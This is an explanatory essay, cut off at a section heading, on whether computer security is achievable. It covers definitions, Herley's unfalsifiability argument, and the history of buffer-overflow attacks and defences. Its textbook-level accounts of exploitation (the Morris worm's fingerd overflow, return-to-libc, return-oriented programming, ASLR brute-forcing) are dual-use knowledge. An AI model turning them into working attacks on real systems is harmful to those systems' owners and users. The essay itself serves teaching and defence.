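# Can computers be made secure? Buffer overflows, attackers who search, and components nobody can check

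## What "secure" means and what it would mean for security to be unsolvable

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers and the information in them from people who would read or change that information, or block access to it, without permission. The field developed around the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which held many users' files. Saltzer and Schroeder reported in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that penetration exercises against a large number of general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and that nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. Fifty years later, the situation looks much the same from outside. Böhme writes in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025) that one contestant at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking competition broke into Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge.

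Some people conclude that nobody will ever make a complex computer system secure. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, predicted in 2002 that security outside cryptography "will remain a mess", a line quoted at the start of Herley's (2016) slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and essayist, has argued the pessimistic case at length. Lipton (2017), in *Is Computer Security Possible?*, left the question open, though he suspected that much of the trouble came from programmers' habit of trusting security to low-level code of a 1960s kind. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that security can be improved but not guaranteed, and offers a theory of why one must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system. The more hopeful answers come largely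 from formal verification, which uses machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. *The HACMS program* (2017) describes an American military research programme that set out to eliminate exploitable bugs in this way.

These people do not all mean the same thing by "secure", or by "possible".

### The vocabulary, on one small server

A shop's web server is a program that waits for requests from the network, sends back pages from a folder of public files, and lets customers log in by comparing what they type with a password file on the same machine. The usual definition of its security has three parts. Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised learns the information, so a stranger cannot read the password file. Integrity means that the information stays accurate and complete, so a stranger cannot create an account by adding a line to the file.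 Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they ask to, so customers can log in. Saltzer and Schroeder listed the corresponding violations in 1975 as unauthorised release, modification and denial of use, and their examples of the last included firing a bullet into the computer.

The triad depends heavily on the word "authorised", as Lundgren and Möller (2017) show in *Defining Information Security*. Suppose kidnappers hold the children of the server's administrator. Until she obeys them, nobody has read, altered or blocked anything, so by the triad the server is still secure, even though the kidnappers could do what they liked with it. A time lock makes its contents unavailable on purpose, so it fails the triad's test of availability, yet it is secure. Lundgren and Möller propose instead that a thing is secure for a given stakeholder when every agent has exactly the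 access to it that is appropriate relative to that stakeholder. The triad will do for most purposes. But a server is secure only relative to somebody's account of who should be able to do what, and people debating whether security is possible can misunderstand each other if they have different accounts in mind.

The server would have a flaw if its program found a page by joining the name in the request to the name of the public folder without checking the result. On most systems, a pair of dots in a file's location means "go up one folder". If the requested name began with enough pairs of dots, followed by the location of the password file, the server would send that file to whoever asked. The University of Wisconsin's *Glossary* lists this trick as directory traversal. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property. The request with the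 dots in it is an *exploit*, an input or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes a known flaw, in this case a line of code that refuses any name leading outside the public folder. A vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as the defenders do not know about it or have no fix for it.

Vulnerabilities need not be programming errors. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* entry also lists configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. If the administrator had copied the password file into the public folder by mistake, the file would be exposed even if every line of the program were correct. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen definitions, one of which covers only a *known* weakness. Under that definition, a server with a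 hundred undiscovered holes has no vulnerabilities. Asking whether systems can be secure requires the broader sense, in which a flaw counts whether or not anybody has found it.

A *threat model* is a description of the attackers and kinds of attack a system has to withstand. The shop's might include anyone who can send requests over the internet, but leave out burglars and dishonest staff. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. For the shop, these points are the page requests, the login form, the administrator's remote connection and the update channel.

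The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry is narrower and covers only the protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. The difference matters for the argument about unsolvability. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, enforces no policy, but a faulty one could drop the check on the dots. The broader definition therefore includes the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the firmware that starts the machine, none of which the shop wrote.

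### Four claims in one word

"Security is unsolvable" can express any of these:

1. No complex system is secure.
2. Nobody can know of any complex system that it is secure.
3. No general method can decide, for every system, whether it is secure.
4. People could build secure systems, but nobody will pay for them.

Suppose the programmer, through care or luck, wrote the shop's server without a single exploitable flaw, and nothing it runs on has one either. Claim 1 is then false, but claim 2 may still be true, because there may be no way to tell this server from one that has flaws. Claim 1 cannot be true while claim 2 is false, since nobody can know that something is secure when it is not. Claim 1 is therefore the stronger claim, and a good argument for claim 2 can leave it unproved, though pessimists often treat such an argument as proof of both.

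Claim 3 is that no mechanical procedure can correctly determine who could gain access to what in every system. Saltzer and Schroeder, for example, ask whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. Looking up his permissions does not settle this, because he may be able to change them, or change who may change them, and so on. Claim 3 could be true even if claim 2 were false. The supplier might route all the server's file access through fifty lines of code and prove that no request to that code ever returns the password file, but a procedure that works for this server need not work for every system. Claim 1 would make claim 3 false for complex systems, because if all of them are insecure, a procedure that always answers "insecure" is always right.

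Claim 4 contradicts claim 1, because it implies that secure servers are possible but not used. For example, a supplier might offer a proven server at ten times the price, and a shop might keep its cheap one because customers cannot see the difference. Claim 4 would be false for a ministry willing to pay any price, but claim 2 might still be true, and the ministry may be unable to buy anything whose security anyone can establish. Someone who believes claim 4 has reason to work on liability law, while someone who believes claim 1 has reason to plan for what to do after a break-in.

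### What a failed attack is worth

A server is insecure if even one request returns the password file, but a million failed requests don't prove that it is secure, because the next one may succeed. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a short proof of this familiar point, with uncomfortable consequences.

Let Y be the set of all things (systems, passwords, ways of working) that will avoid bad outcomes. Whether something belongs to Y depends on its whole future, so no observation can show that it does. Observation therefore can't refute the claim that some measure X is *necessary* for security, meaning that every member of Y has X. Refuting it would require showing that something without X belongs to Y. The claim that X is *sufficient*, meaning that everything with X belongs to Y, can be refuted by a single successful attack on something that has X.

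Herley was criticizing security advice. People add precautions when new attacks appear, but no evidence can show that a precaution is unnecessary, so precautions pile up. He had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't prove that a stronger password is unnecessary, since the bad outcome may not have happened yet. Even a rule that is impossible to follow can't be shown to be unnecessary. One such rule is that every account needs its own strong random password. With 100 accounts and 40 bits of randomness in each password, a user must remember 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits, plus log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits for which password goes with which account. That is about as much information as the first 1,362 places of π.

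The same reasoning applies to the pessimists, although Herley does not aim it at them. "No complex system is secure" means that simplicity is necessary for security, and no observation could refute that claim. The long record of break-ins is consistent with it, but fifty years without break-ins would be too. The record still matters, because if every large system that skilled people have seriously attacked has been broken into, that is a reason to expect the same of the next one. But the record alone cannot establish claim 1, that *no* complex system is secure, without an explanation of *why* complex systems must fail.

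Security can instead be defined by what *can* happen rather than what *will*. If nobody can read the password file, nobody will. But "cannot" is no easier to observe, so a defender has to prove it, and a proof needs assumptions about the attacker. Herley notes that if defenders wrongly assume attackers cannot break a certain cipher, a successful attack exposes the error. But if they demand longer passwords because they assume attackers can get hold of the password file, nothing that happens will ever show that they assumed too much. In *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley (2017) illustrates a hidden assumption with a customer who has a password of twenty random characters and changes it four times a day. The password does no good if an intruder's program on her machine records what she types.

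Engineers seem to do better with bridges, which they rate for forty tonnes and people then drive over. The difference is partly in the wording. Herley's result applies to predictions with no time limit, whereas a bridge's rating specifies a load and assumes a design life and a schedule of inspections. A supplier could make the same sort of claim about the server, for example that nobody with ordinary network access and $100,000 to spend will read the password file this year. Such a claim is useful because it can turn out to be false. Böhme (2025) similarly argues that security is a matter of degree, which defenders should measure by what an attack costs. He uses a bug bounty, a standing reward for reported flaws, as a gauge. If the reward brings in no successful attack, the system is at least as secure as the sum on offer. This is probably the closest thing software has to a load rating,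 although it depends on enough capable people having tried for the money.

Some differences between bridges and software remain after the rewording. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty-nine, so one test covers every lighter load. Software does not work this way, and a server that handles a million page names correctly can fail on the one with the dots. Past traffic on a bridge is also a fair sample of future traffic, whereas an attacker picks a request precisely because no customer would ever send it. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that normal use does not expose these flaws because it does not include attempts at improper access. The bridge's rating does not cover deliberate attack either, so it tells an engineer very little about whether the bridge would survive one.

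### The argument, in numbered steps

The case for calling security unsolvable usually runs like this:

1. Complex software contains flaws, and some of them are vulnerabilities.
2. Testing cannot find them all.
3. Attackers search for the ones that remain, and they need only one.
4. The owners of a system cannot check the hardware and software underneath it.
5. So an attacker can break the system.

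Lipton gives a good example of the first two steps. In 2017 Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, found that its servers had been leaking private data because of a bug the press named Cloudbleed. A program on those servers read through web pages piece by piece and stopped when its position *equalled* the end of the block of memory that held the page. Other parts of the code could push the position past the end, so the two were never equal and the program kept reading into memory it should not have read. A test for "equal or greater" would have stopped it. Another program had generated the faulty line. Cloudflare's engineers had spent hours checking their new page-reading software for security problems, but the flaw was in the old software. It did no harm until the move to the new version changed the code around it, so tests of the old software before the move could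 have passed indefinitely.

The steps do not quite establish claim 1, though, because steps 2 and 4 are about what people can find out, while step 5 is about what is actually in the system. A processor that nobody can inspect may still be sound. Steps 2 and 4 directly support claim 2, that nobody can know. To reach step 5, the argument needs a much stronger step 1 than "all software has bugs". At least one vulnerability must survive all the testing and patching and be within reach of an attacker in the threat model. Step 2 is also only about testing, so it does not rule out proofs, or programming languages that prevent programmers from writing certain kinds of flaw.

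Step 3 is true of the shop, where one request yields the whole file. It is less true of a modern phone. According to Böhme (2025), the ability to read and write the memory of the kernel (the core of the operating system) was enough for an attacker a few years ago, but today it is only the start of a year's work. Finding a chain of flaws is harder and more expensive than finding a single flaw. "Can break" in step 5 therefore needs a price and a date, for the same reason that the bridge needs its figure of forty tonnes.

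## How a buffer overflow hands control to an attacker

A *buffer overflow* can give a stranger control of the whole machine, whereas the missing check on the dots in the shop's server would give them one file. The overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the surplus overwrites adjacent memory. A study for the US Air Force described the problem in 1972, and worms were still using it in 2003 to take over tens of thousands of computers within minutes. That makes it a good test of whether people can get rid of a kind of flaw once they understand it.

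### Memory, buffers and the stack

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered boxes. Each box holds one byte, a number from 0 to 255, and the number on the box is its address. A byte can stand for a letter (65 is a capital A), for part of a larger number, or for part of an instruction to the processor, such as "add these two numbers" or "carry on from address 5200". On most machines of the period, nothing in the box recorded what the byte stood for. If the processor came to a byte while fetching its next instruction, it treated that byte as an instruction.

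A *buffer* is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data it is about to receive, such as 16 bytes for the name a customer types into a login form.

Programs consist of many short routines that call one another. When somebody logs in to the shop, the server's main program calls a login routine, and when that routine finishes, the processor has to go back to the instruction after the call. So at the moment of the call, the processor stores the address of that instruction, the *return address*, on the *call stack*. This is an area of memory that works like a pile of notes, where each call puts a note on top and each return takes the top one off. The stack also holds the routine's buffers and other temporary values, so that all that memory becomes free at once when the routine ends. This puts text from a stranger a few bytes away from the address that determines what the processor does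 next. On most machines the stack grows towards lower addresses while a program fills a buffer towards higher ones, so text that runs past the end of the buffer runs towards the return address.

Whether text can run past the end of a buffer depends on the programming language. In C, the language of Unix and much other system software, a routine that copies text into a buffer typically receives only the address of the buffer's first byte, so it can't check the buffer's length. C leaves it to the programmer to make sure the text fits. One of C's standard routines, `gets`, reads a line of input and keeps writing until the line ends, even if it has already filled the buffer.

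### Twenty-four bytes

Suppose the login routine keeps three things on the stack, in 24 bytes of memory. The table shows them after three different inputs. (It leaves out the zero byte that C adds to mark the end of a text.)

| Addresses | Purpose | Input: "alice" | Input: 20 letters A | Input: 24 letters A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1015 | buffer for the name | alice | sixteen As | sixteen As |
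| 1016–1019 | 0 until the customer gives the right password | 0 | 1,094,795,585 | 1,094,795,585 |
| 1020–1023 | return address | 5200 | 5200 | 1,094,795,585 |

With "alice", five bytes go into the buffer and nothing else changes.

With twenty letters, the last four overwrite the value that records whether the customer has logged in. Four bytes of 65, read as a single number, make 1,094,795,585. If the program takes any number other than 0 to mean "logged in", the stranger gets in without a password. The return address is intact, so the program keeps running normally.

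If the stranger enters twenty-four letters, the last four replace the return address. The login routine still runs to its end. The processor then fetches the return address and tries to continue from address 1,094,795,585, where there is probably nothing, so the operating system stops the program. Nobody can log in until someone restarts it. The shop has lost availability, but the stranger has gained nothing else.

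An attacker would choose the last four bytes to encode the number 1000. The processor then "returns" to the start of the buffer and treats the bytes there as instructions. If the attacker has sent instructions in place of a name, the processor carries them out with all the server's permissions. Attackers usually send a few instructions that start a command interpreter, a program that runs any command it receives. These would barely fit in sixteen bytes, but real buffers are often much larger.

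### The worm of November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet, which then linked about 60,000 machines. Spafford (1988) reports in *The Internet Worm Program* that it spread to thousands of them and disrupted normal work for many days. Spafford called it a worm because it could run by itself and send full working copies of itself to other machines. It destroyed no data, but machines slowed to a halt because they filled up with copies. Each copy was supposed to look for others on the same machine and sometimes quit, but the check worked badly and one copy in seven skipped it.

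The worm guessed passwords and had several other ways in. One was the finger service, a small program called fingerd that answered requests over the network about a machine's users. The security company Rapid7 (2019) printed the two relevant lines of fingerd's source code. `char line[512]` sets aside a buffer of 512 bytes, and `gets(line)` reads the incoming request into that buffer, however long the request is. The worm sent 536 bytes, 24 more than the buffer could hold.

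Torek (1988), a programmer who dissected the message that month, reports in *Insecure hardware* that it began with 400 bytes, each an instruction for a VAX, the type of computer under attack, to do nothing and go on to the next instruction. Then came a short piece of machine code, many zeros, and a hand-made imitation of the values that a VAX saves on the stack when it calls a routine. The example above glosses over the attacker's need to know where in memory the buffer is, which varied a little from machine to machine. The 400 idle bytes, which Eichin and Rochlis (1989) call a "runway" in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, solved this problem because a return address pointing to any of them would lead the processor through the rest to the machine code.

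On a VAX, according to Rapid7's diagram, four other saved values of four bytes each lie between the buffer and the return address, so the forged return address sat in bytes 529 to 532 of the message. Some of those other values cause trouble if they hold something unexpected, so Morris had to imitate them fairly closely. When fingerd finished its work, it returned into its own buffer and started a command interpreter connected to the attacking machine. The attacking machine used the interpreter to send over the rest of the worm.

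The worm's overflow changed a return address in fingerd so that it pointed into the buffer. Some later accounts say that it instead overwrote the name of a file that fingerd was about to run, but they are wrong. Spafford, who worked from three reverse-engineered versions of the worm that agreed in all but minor details, states that the return address was changed. Eichin and Rochlis, who belonged to the MIT team that took the worm apart, describe the same mechanism, as do Torek's post and the entry on fingerd in UC Davis' *Vulnerability Description*. Eichin and Rochlis also mention a program at MIT that was mostly copied from fingerd, including the flaw. The attack could not work on this program because it ended by exiting instead of returning, so the processor never used the changed address. Exiting would not have protected it if the attack had worked by changing a file name earlier on.

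The MIT program also shows how much an exploit depends on incidental details of its target. Sun's version of fingerd had the same bug, but the worm carried only VAX instructions for this attack, so on Sun machines it only crashed fingerd. Few network services needed fixing. The Berkeley group that maintained this version of Unix checked its network services and found only one besides fingerd that used `gets`.

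### When data becomes instruction

Torek argued that this attack would have failed if the VAX had refused to run instructions from memory that a program could write to, because the code in the buffer would have been useless. He was replying to another programmer, Rahul Dhesi, who thought that keeping instructions and data in separate parts of memory would probably not have stopped the attack, because the stack holds return addresses as well as data. Torek conceded that an attacker could still have replaced the return address.

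The worm worked because the processor treated some bytes of the message as instructions and others as an address to follow. Even if a machine prevents bytes in a message from running as instructions, an attacker can still point the return address at code the program already has in memory. Torek also suggested starting each program's stack at a slightly random place, which operating systems adopted as a standard defence many years later.

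The same worm could also break in without an overflow, through sendmail, the program that delivered mail on most Unix machines. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a sender put commands where the recipient's address should go. Many suppliers shipped sendmail with this option available, and the worm used it to run its commands. Because no buffer overflowed, neither length checks nor a safer language would have stopped this attack.

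In both attacks, text from a stranger arrives as data, and a later component treats part of it as a command. In sendmail's case, that component was a command interpreter. Similarly, the dots in the request to the shop's server arrive as part of a name, and the operating system treats them as a direction. The overflow is the most drastic version because the processor itself runs the stranger's text, and after that the checks in the original program have no effect.

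### From the Air Force study to Slammer

*Memory Corruption Attacks* (Meer, 2010) traces the first documented memory corruption attack to the Computer Security Technology Planning Study, an October 1972 report for the US Air Force. The study describes an operating system routine that moved information between the system's memory and a user's. The routine did not properly check the addresses it received, so a user could write over part of the operating system, insert code and "seize control of the machine".

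An unchecked address is a different mistake from an overlong input, but the study covers both. It requires a secure system to check that incoming data does not overflow the array meant to hold it (an array is a block of memory divided into equal slots). It also describes how testers on a Honeywell computer made a program written in the language FORTRAN jump into an array that they had filled with instructions. All the elements of Morris's attack were therefore in print sixteen years before he used them. But the study mainly dealt with hostile users who could write programs on the machine, so a reader could have finished it without thinking about a stranger who can only send one line of text.

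Meer lists no further attack until the worm of 1988. Within a month of it, the American authorities had set up CERT, an emergency centre where people could report such incidents, and in January 1989 CERT warned of an overflow in the Unix program for changing passwords. The timeline then has few entries until February 1995, when Thomas Lopatic explained on a public mailing list how to overflow a widely used web server. Meer mainly covered two operating systems and sources in English, so some of the gaps may be due to what he left out. People who knew the technique also had reasons to keep it secret.

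In November 1996 Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. In Meer's judgement, it became the most referenced paper on this kind of attack. Levy explained the stack to people who had never thought about it and took them through an overflow from start to finish, turning a clever trick into a procedure that a patient student could follow. By April 1998 there was a similar guide for Windows, and nine of the thirteen advisories that CERT issued that year involved buffer overflows. Levy's article made the skill much easier to learn, but it was not the only cause of these developments, since Lopatic's post came first and the web was connecting far more machines to strangers in those years.

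Code Red followed in July 2001, using an overflow in a component of Microsoft's web server. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under fourteen hours on 19 July. Early on, the number of infections doubled about every 37 minutes.

SQL Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database program, spread on 25 January 2003. It infected at least 75,000 machines, fewer than Code Red, but at first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. It reached about 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too quickly for any administrator to read a warning and act on it. Code Red had to open a connection to each victim and wait for an answer. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network message, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its network link allowed.

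Neither worm used a zero-day. Microsoft had published a patch about a month before Code Red and about six months before Slammer.

### Why understanding the flaw did not end it

One possible explanation is ignorance, and for 1988 there is good evidence of it. In *a holiday gift from Robert "wormer" Morris*, Ferencz (1988) quotes Paul Vixie, an engineer at the computer maker DEC, who had long known about the hole in sendmail and thought it was common knowledge, but called the fingerd bug "a big surprise". Morris seems to have worked out the attack for himself. In an email that Meer reproduces, he recalls hearing people worry that an overflow might change the *next variable*, like the login record in the table above. While reading the source of fingerd, he had the idea of sending code and making the program jump to it. One visitor to MIT on the night of the worm later recalled guessing the method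 from confused reports and reproducing it soon afterwards, so it was not especially hard to find for someone with a reason to look.

Yet Spafford says that experienced C programmers knew about the problems with `gets` and similar routines and kept using them anyway. He and Vixie are probably talking about different kinds of knowledge. Programmers knew that an overlong line could damage memory, but few had thought through what an attacker could do by choosing the damage. After 1996 anyone could read about this, so ignorance does little to explain Code Red and even less to explain Slammer.

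The choice of programming language strongly affects how easily buffer overflows occur. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) looked back at Multics, a shared operating system from the 1960s written largely in the language PL/I. They found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of its security problems. In PL/I, a piece of text has a declared maximum length, and if a program copies something longer into it, the compiled code cuts off the excess. They conclude that overflows are very hard to produce in PL/I and very hard to avoid in C.

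Other differences complicate the comparison. Multics also refused to run data as instructions, and its stack grew in the other direction, so an overflow would have run into unused memory instead of the routine's own return address. Both protections came from the hardware, and a C program running on it would have benefited too. Far fewer people ever attacked Multics than attack Windows. Karger and Schell had both helped to develop Multics, but they acknowledge that it had other holes. They tested its security themselves in the 1970s and found serious vulnerabilities, so skilled people could still break into a system without overflows.

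Multics was one of several exceptions. *Range-Checks and Recklessness*, a blog post, recounts that Algol, Pascal and Ada, among other languages that predate C's dominance, kept track of the size of an array so that a program could check every access while it ran. Programmers in the 1980s argued about whether to leave these checks on in finished software, because they worried that the checks would slow programs down. Intel's 80286 processor had an instruction for them. So people had working tools to prevent this flaw well before Morris. Much of the industry chose a language without the check, for reasons that seemed good when computers were slow and most users of a machine knew one another.

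That choice became very hard to undo. Eichin and Rochlis report that the library routine in fingerd existed only for compatibility with older programs, and that nobody should have needed it after 1979. Spafford complained in 1988 that the coming official standard for C would include routines of this kind. It did, and `gets` stayed in the standard until 2011. Removing it earlier would have broken programs that worked. Programmers also copied old code, with its flaws, into new programs, as the people who wrote the MIT program did.

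Slammer attacked a service that was new in the 2000 version of Microsoft's database, four years after Levy's article, so old code in the ordinary sense can't explain it. But the industry was still writing such software in C and its close relative C++, with the libraries, tools and trained programmers that came with them. Patches for both worms also existed before the worms did, so much of the damage in 2001 and 2003 came from machines whose owners had not installed a free patch. A change of language would not have helped those owners with the software they were already running.

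This history is strong but limited evidence for the first step of the pessimists' argument, that complex software contains flaws and some are vulnerabilities. Suppose a large C program copies data into a buffer at 5,000 places, and its programmers get the length right 999 times out of 1,000, independently each time. They can expect five overflows, and the chance of none is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Better training might reduce the error rate a little. A language that checks the length itself takes all 5,000 decisions away from the programmers and leaves one piece of checking machinery to get right. The calculation therefore gives a reason to expect overflows in large C programs, but not in every complex system.

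## Defences against buffer overflows and the attacks that got past them

By the late 1990s there was too much software in C to rewrite, so defenders mostly let overflows happen and tried to stop attackers from exploiting them. Each of these defences relied on attackers needing a particular step, such as changing the return address or running code from the buffer, and attackers learned to do without it. Defences that stop the overflow itself have worked much better.

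### Canaries

StackGuard, which Crispin Cowan and colleagues introduced in 1998, puts a *canary* next to the return address on the stack. The canary is a number that a routine stores when it starts and checks just before it returns. An overflow that runs from the buffer to the return address also overwrites the canary, and if the number has changed, the program stops. An attacker who doesn't know the number can't include it in the message to keep the canary unchanged.

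In the shop's login routine, the canary would sit just below the return address:

| Addresses | Purpose | Input: "alice" | Input: 20 letters A | Input: 28 letters A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1015 | buffer for the name | alice | sixteen As | sixteen As |
| 1016–1019 | 0 until the customer gives the right password | 0 | 1,094,795,585 | 1,094,795,585 |
| 1020–1023 | canary | 739,201,846 | 739,201,846 | 1,094,795,585 |
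| 1024–1027 | return address | 5200 | 5200 | 1,094,795,585 |

If the stranger types twenty-eight letters, they overwrite the canary, so the check fails and the program stops before it can follow the false address. But twenty letters still let the stranger log in without a password, because the overflow ends before it reaches the canary.

Even an attacker who wants the return address can sometimes avoid the canary. If an overflow changes a *pointer* (a stored address that the program will later use), the program may then write the attacker's data over the return address and leave the canary intact. A separate flaw that lets the attacker read memory may also reveal the canary's value. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) credits two hackers, Bulba and Kil3r, with bypassing both StackGuard and StackShield, a similar tool that kept a second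 copy of the return address. A later tool, ProPolice, rearranged the stack so that an overflowing buffer was less likely to reach other variables, which would have protected the shop's login record. But attackers had also turned to the *heap*, the area for data that must outlast a single routine, where there are no return addresses for a canary to guard.

### Memory that cannot run

Torek suggested in 1988 that a machine should refuse to run instructions from memory a program can write to. A programmer known as Solar Designer brought this to Linux as a patch that covered only the stack. The fuller version, W⊕X ("write or execute but not both"), applies the rule to all of a program's memory. Linux users could get it through a patch called PaX, OpenBSD built it in, and Windows XP adopted it once AMD and Intel had added the necessary marker to their processors.

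Solar Designer also published a way around this defence in 1997, according to *Return-oriented programming* (Shacham, 2008). Nearly every Unix program has C's standard library, *libc*, in memory. Its `system` routine runs whatever command it receives. An attacker can therefore replace the return address with the address of `system` and put a command where `system` expects one. This became known as a return-to-libc attack, and it runs only code that was already in memory.

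Defenders still thought W⊕X worth having because the attack looked limited. It could call one library routine after another but couldn't branch or loop as an ordinary program does, and the maintainers of libc could remove the most dangerous routines. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that attackers could get past both limits.

Shacham's method uses scraps of two or three instructions that end in a return instruction, and doesn't call any routines. On Intel's x86 processors, instructions vary in length and nothing separates them, so a processor that starts reading one byte late finds different instructions. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, in which a reader can find "head" inside "the address". The return instruction is a single byte, 195, and wherever that byte occurs, even in the middle of another instruction, the bytes before it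 may form a usable scrap. Shacham's search program worked backwards from every such byte in one version of libc and found thousands of useful scraps.

To run these scraps of code, the attacker overflows the stack with a list of their addresses. A return instruction takes the next address off the stack and jumps to it. The scrap at that address performs a small operation, such as fetching a number or adding two numbers, and then its own return instruction jumps to the next address in the list. The attacker can also build loops by changing where in the list the next address comes from. The list works as a program, but the processor only reads it as data, so W⊕X does not block it.

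After testing one library, Shacham conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code contains enough scraps for arbitrary computation. *Return-Oriented Programming*, the full account that followed, argues that the technique also works on SPARC, a very different processor design. SPARC instructions all have the same length, so the attack has to work there without the accidental instructions found in x86 code.

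### Hiding the addresses

For both attacks, the attacker needs to know where the library is in memory. With *address-space layout randomisation*, or ASLR, the operating system shifts the stack, the program's own code and the libraries by random amounts when a program starts. Torek had suggested something similar for the stack. The defence works only if attackers can neither guess nor find out these amounts.

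An address is harder to guess when more of its bits are random. On a 32-bit machine, PaX did not randomize the lowest 12 bits of a library's address because memory comes in pages of a fixed size, and it kept the top 4 fixed to avoid breaking up large blocks of memory. The remaining 16 bits allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 positions.

Shacham and colleagues tested this on Apache, a widely used web server, with both PaX and W⊕X switched on. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so they added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle component. Apache starts copies of itself to handle visitors, and every copy has the same memory layout. Each probe overflowed the buffer with a guess at the address of a library routine that makes a program pause. If the guess was wrong, that copy crashed, the connection closed at once, and Apache started another copy. If the guess was right, the connection hung for sixteen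 seconds. An attacker could then work out every other address in the library from that one, because the randomisation had moved the library as a block.

An attacker who tries the 65,536 positions in turn is equally likely to succeed at any of them, so the average number of guesses is (65,536 + 1)/2, or about 32,768. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds and averaged 216, which works out to roughly 150 guesses a second.

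Choosing a new random layout after every crash only doubles the average number of probes an attacker needs, as adding one more random bit would. Each guess then has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success, regardless of earlier guesses, so the average rises to 65,536 probes.

Adding bits helps much more. Twenty bits, about the most possible on a 32-bit machine without major changes to its memory system, would multiply the 216 seconds by 2⁴, to just under an hour. A 64-bit machine has at least 40 bits to spare, so at the same speed the average attack would take 2²⁴ × 216 seconds, or about 115 years.

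A critic on the security mailing list Dailydave complained that the experiment was set up to succeed. The two machines shared a local network, Apache allowed 150 connections at once, and a quirk in the contents of its stack saved the attacker from guessing another 24 bits. The criticism is fair as far as the 216 seconds go, since a network a hundred times slower could turn them into six hours. Shacham and colleagues estimate that without the quirk, the attacker would have to search 25 bits if the two locations can be guessed one after the other, which would take about 31 hours at the speed of their experiment. If the attacker has to guess both at once, they put the search at 40 bits, which makes the attack hopeless. Their result shows that 16 bits are far too few, but not that every overflow on a 32-bit machine could be exploited in a few minutes.

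Tens of thousands of crashes should be noticeable, and the PaX developers suggested a program to watch for them. But if the program reacts only when there are ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and expect to succeed in about two and a half days. If it shuts the server down at the first crash, anyone who can cause a crash can take the server offline.

On 64-bit machines, attackers generally look for a leaked address instead of guessing. Some flaws let an attacker read part of a program's memory, and one leaked library address is enough to locate the rest of the library. The attacker then often needs two flaws, one for reading memory and one for writing to it. ASLR therefore makes attacks on modern machines harder, but it depends on keeping secret the addresses that the program constantly uses.

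### Restricting where a program may jump

Return-oriented programming makes a program jump to places where no programmer meant it to go. *Control-flow integrity* is a family of defences that check for this. The compiler works out which destinations each jump or return could legitimately have, and adds checks that stop the running program if it is about to go anywhere else. A *shadow stack* keeps protected copies of the return addresses, and each return is checked against its copy. Since 2018, Apple's phones have used a related method in which the processor attaches a cryptographic code to an address and checks the code before following the address.

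If the compiler can't tell exactly where a jump should lead, these checks have to allow several destinations, and an attacker may be able to build an attack out of permitted jumps. The bigger gap is that some attacks don't need a wrong jump at all. In the table above, the stranger who types twenty letters gets in even though every jump and return goes where it should. In a *data-only attack* like this one, the attacker changes the information the program uses to make decisions, and the program still runs its normal instructions.

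### The weird machine

Around 2011, researchers began to describe what these attacks have in common. *Exploit Programming*, by Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, described "weird machines" inside the programs that hackers attack. A weird machine is the unintended computer that an attacker can program once a flaw has put a system into a state its designers did not foresee. An exploit is a program for that computer, with the attacker's inputs as its instructions.

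Dullien (2011), a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, explained in a set of slides how such a machine comes about. A working program moves among states that its designers intended, such as "waiting for a name" or "logged in after a correct password". When an overflow corrupts memory, the program enters a state that no correct run could produce. Its code continues to process inputs, and each input moves it from one such state to another. Most of these steps end in a crash, but Dullien pointed out that an ordinary processor is similar, since at any given moment most possible instructions would crash it too. The attacker has to find the few steps that do something useful and put them in order. In return-oriented programming, the addresses on the stack are almost literally the instructions of the new machine.

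This helps explain why it is so hard to judge how serious a flaw is by looking at it. Shacham and colleagues describe a flaw in Apache that the server's own developers had said could do nothing worse than cause crashes on 32-bit machines. Within days, a group called Gobbles released a working exploit, and the developers withdrew their assessment. They had understood how the flaw affected the program they had written, but not what an attacker could make the program do once the flaw was triggered.

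The idea also suggests why attackers often got past the partial defences. W⊕X and control-flow integrity each remove a different way of giving the weird machine instructions, but an attacker can often use the ways that remain. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien argues that many countermeasures are too specific and that attackers will get past them. He doesn't conclude that every flaw leads to an exploit, though, because some software can be designed so that even an attacker who corrupts its memory once provably gains nothing.

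### Languages that check

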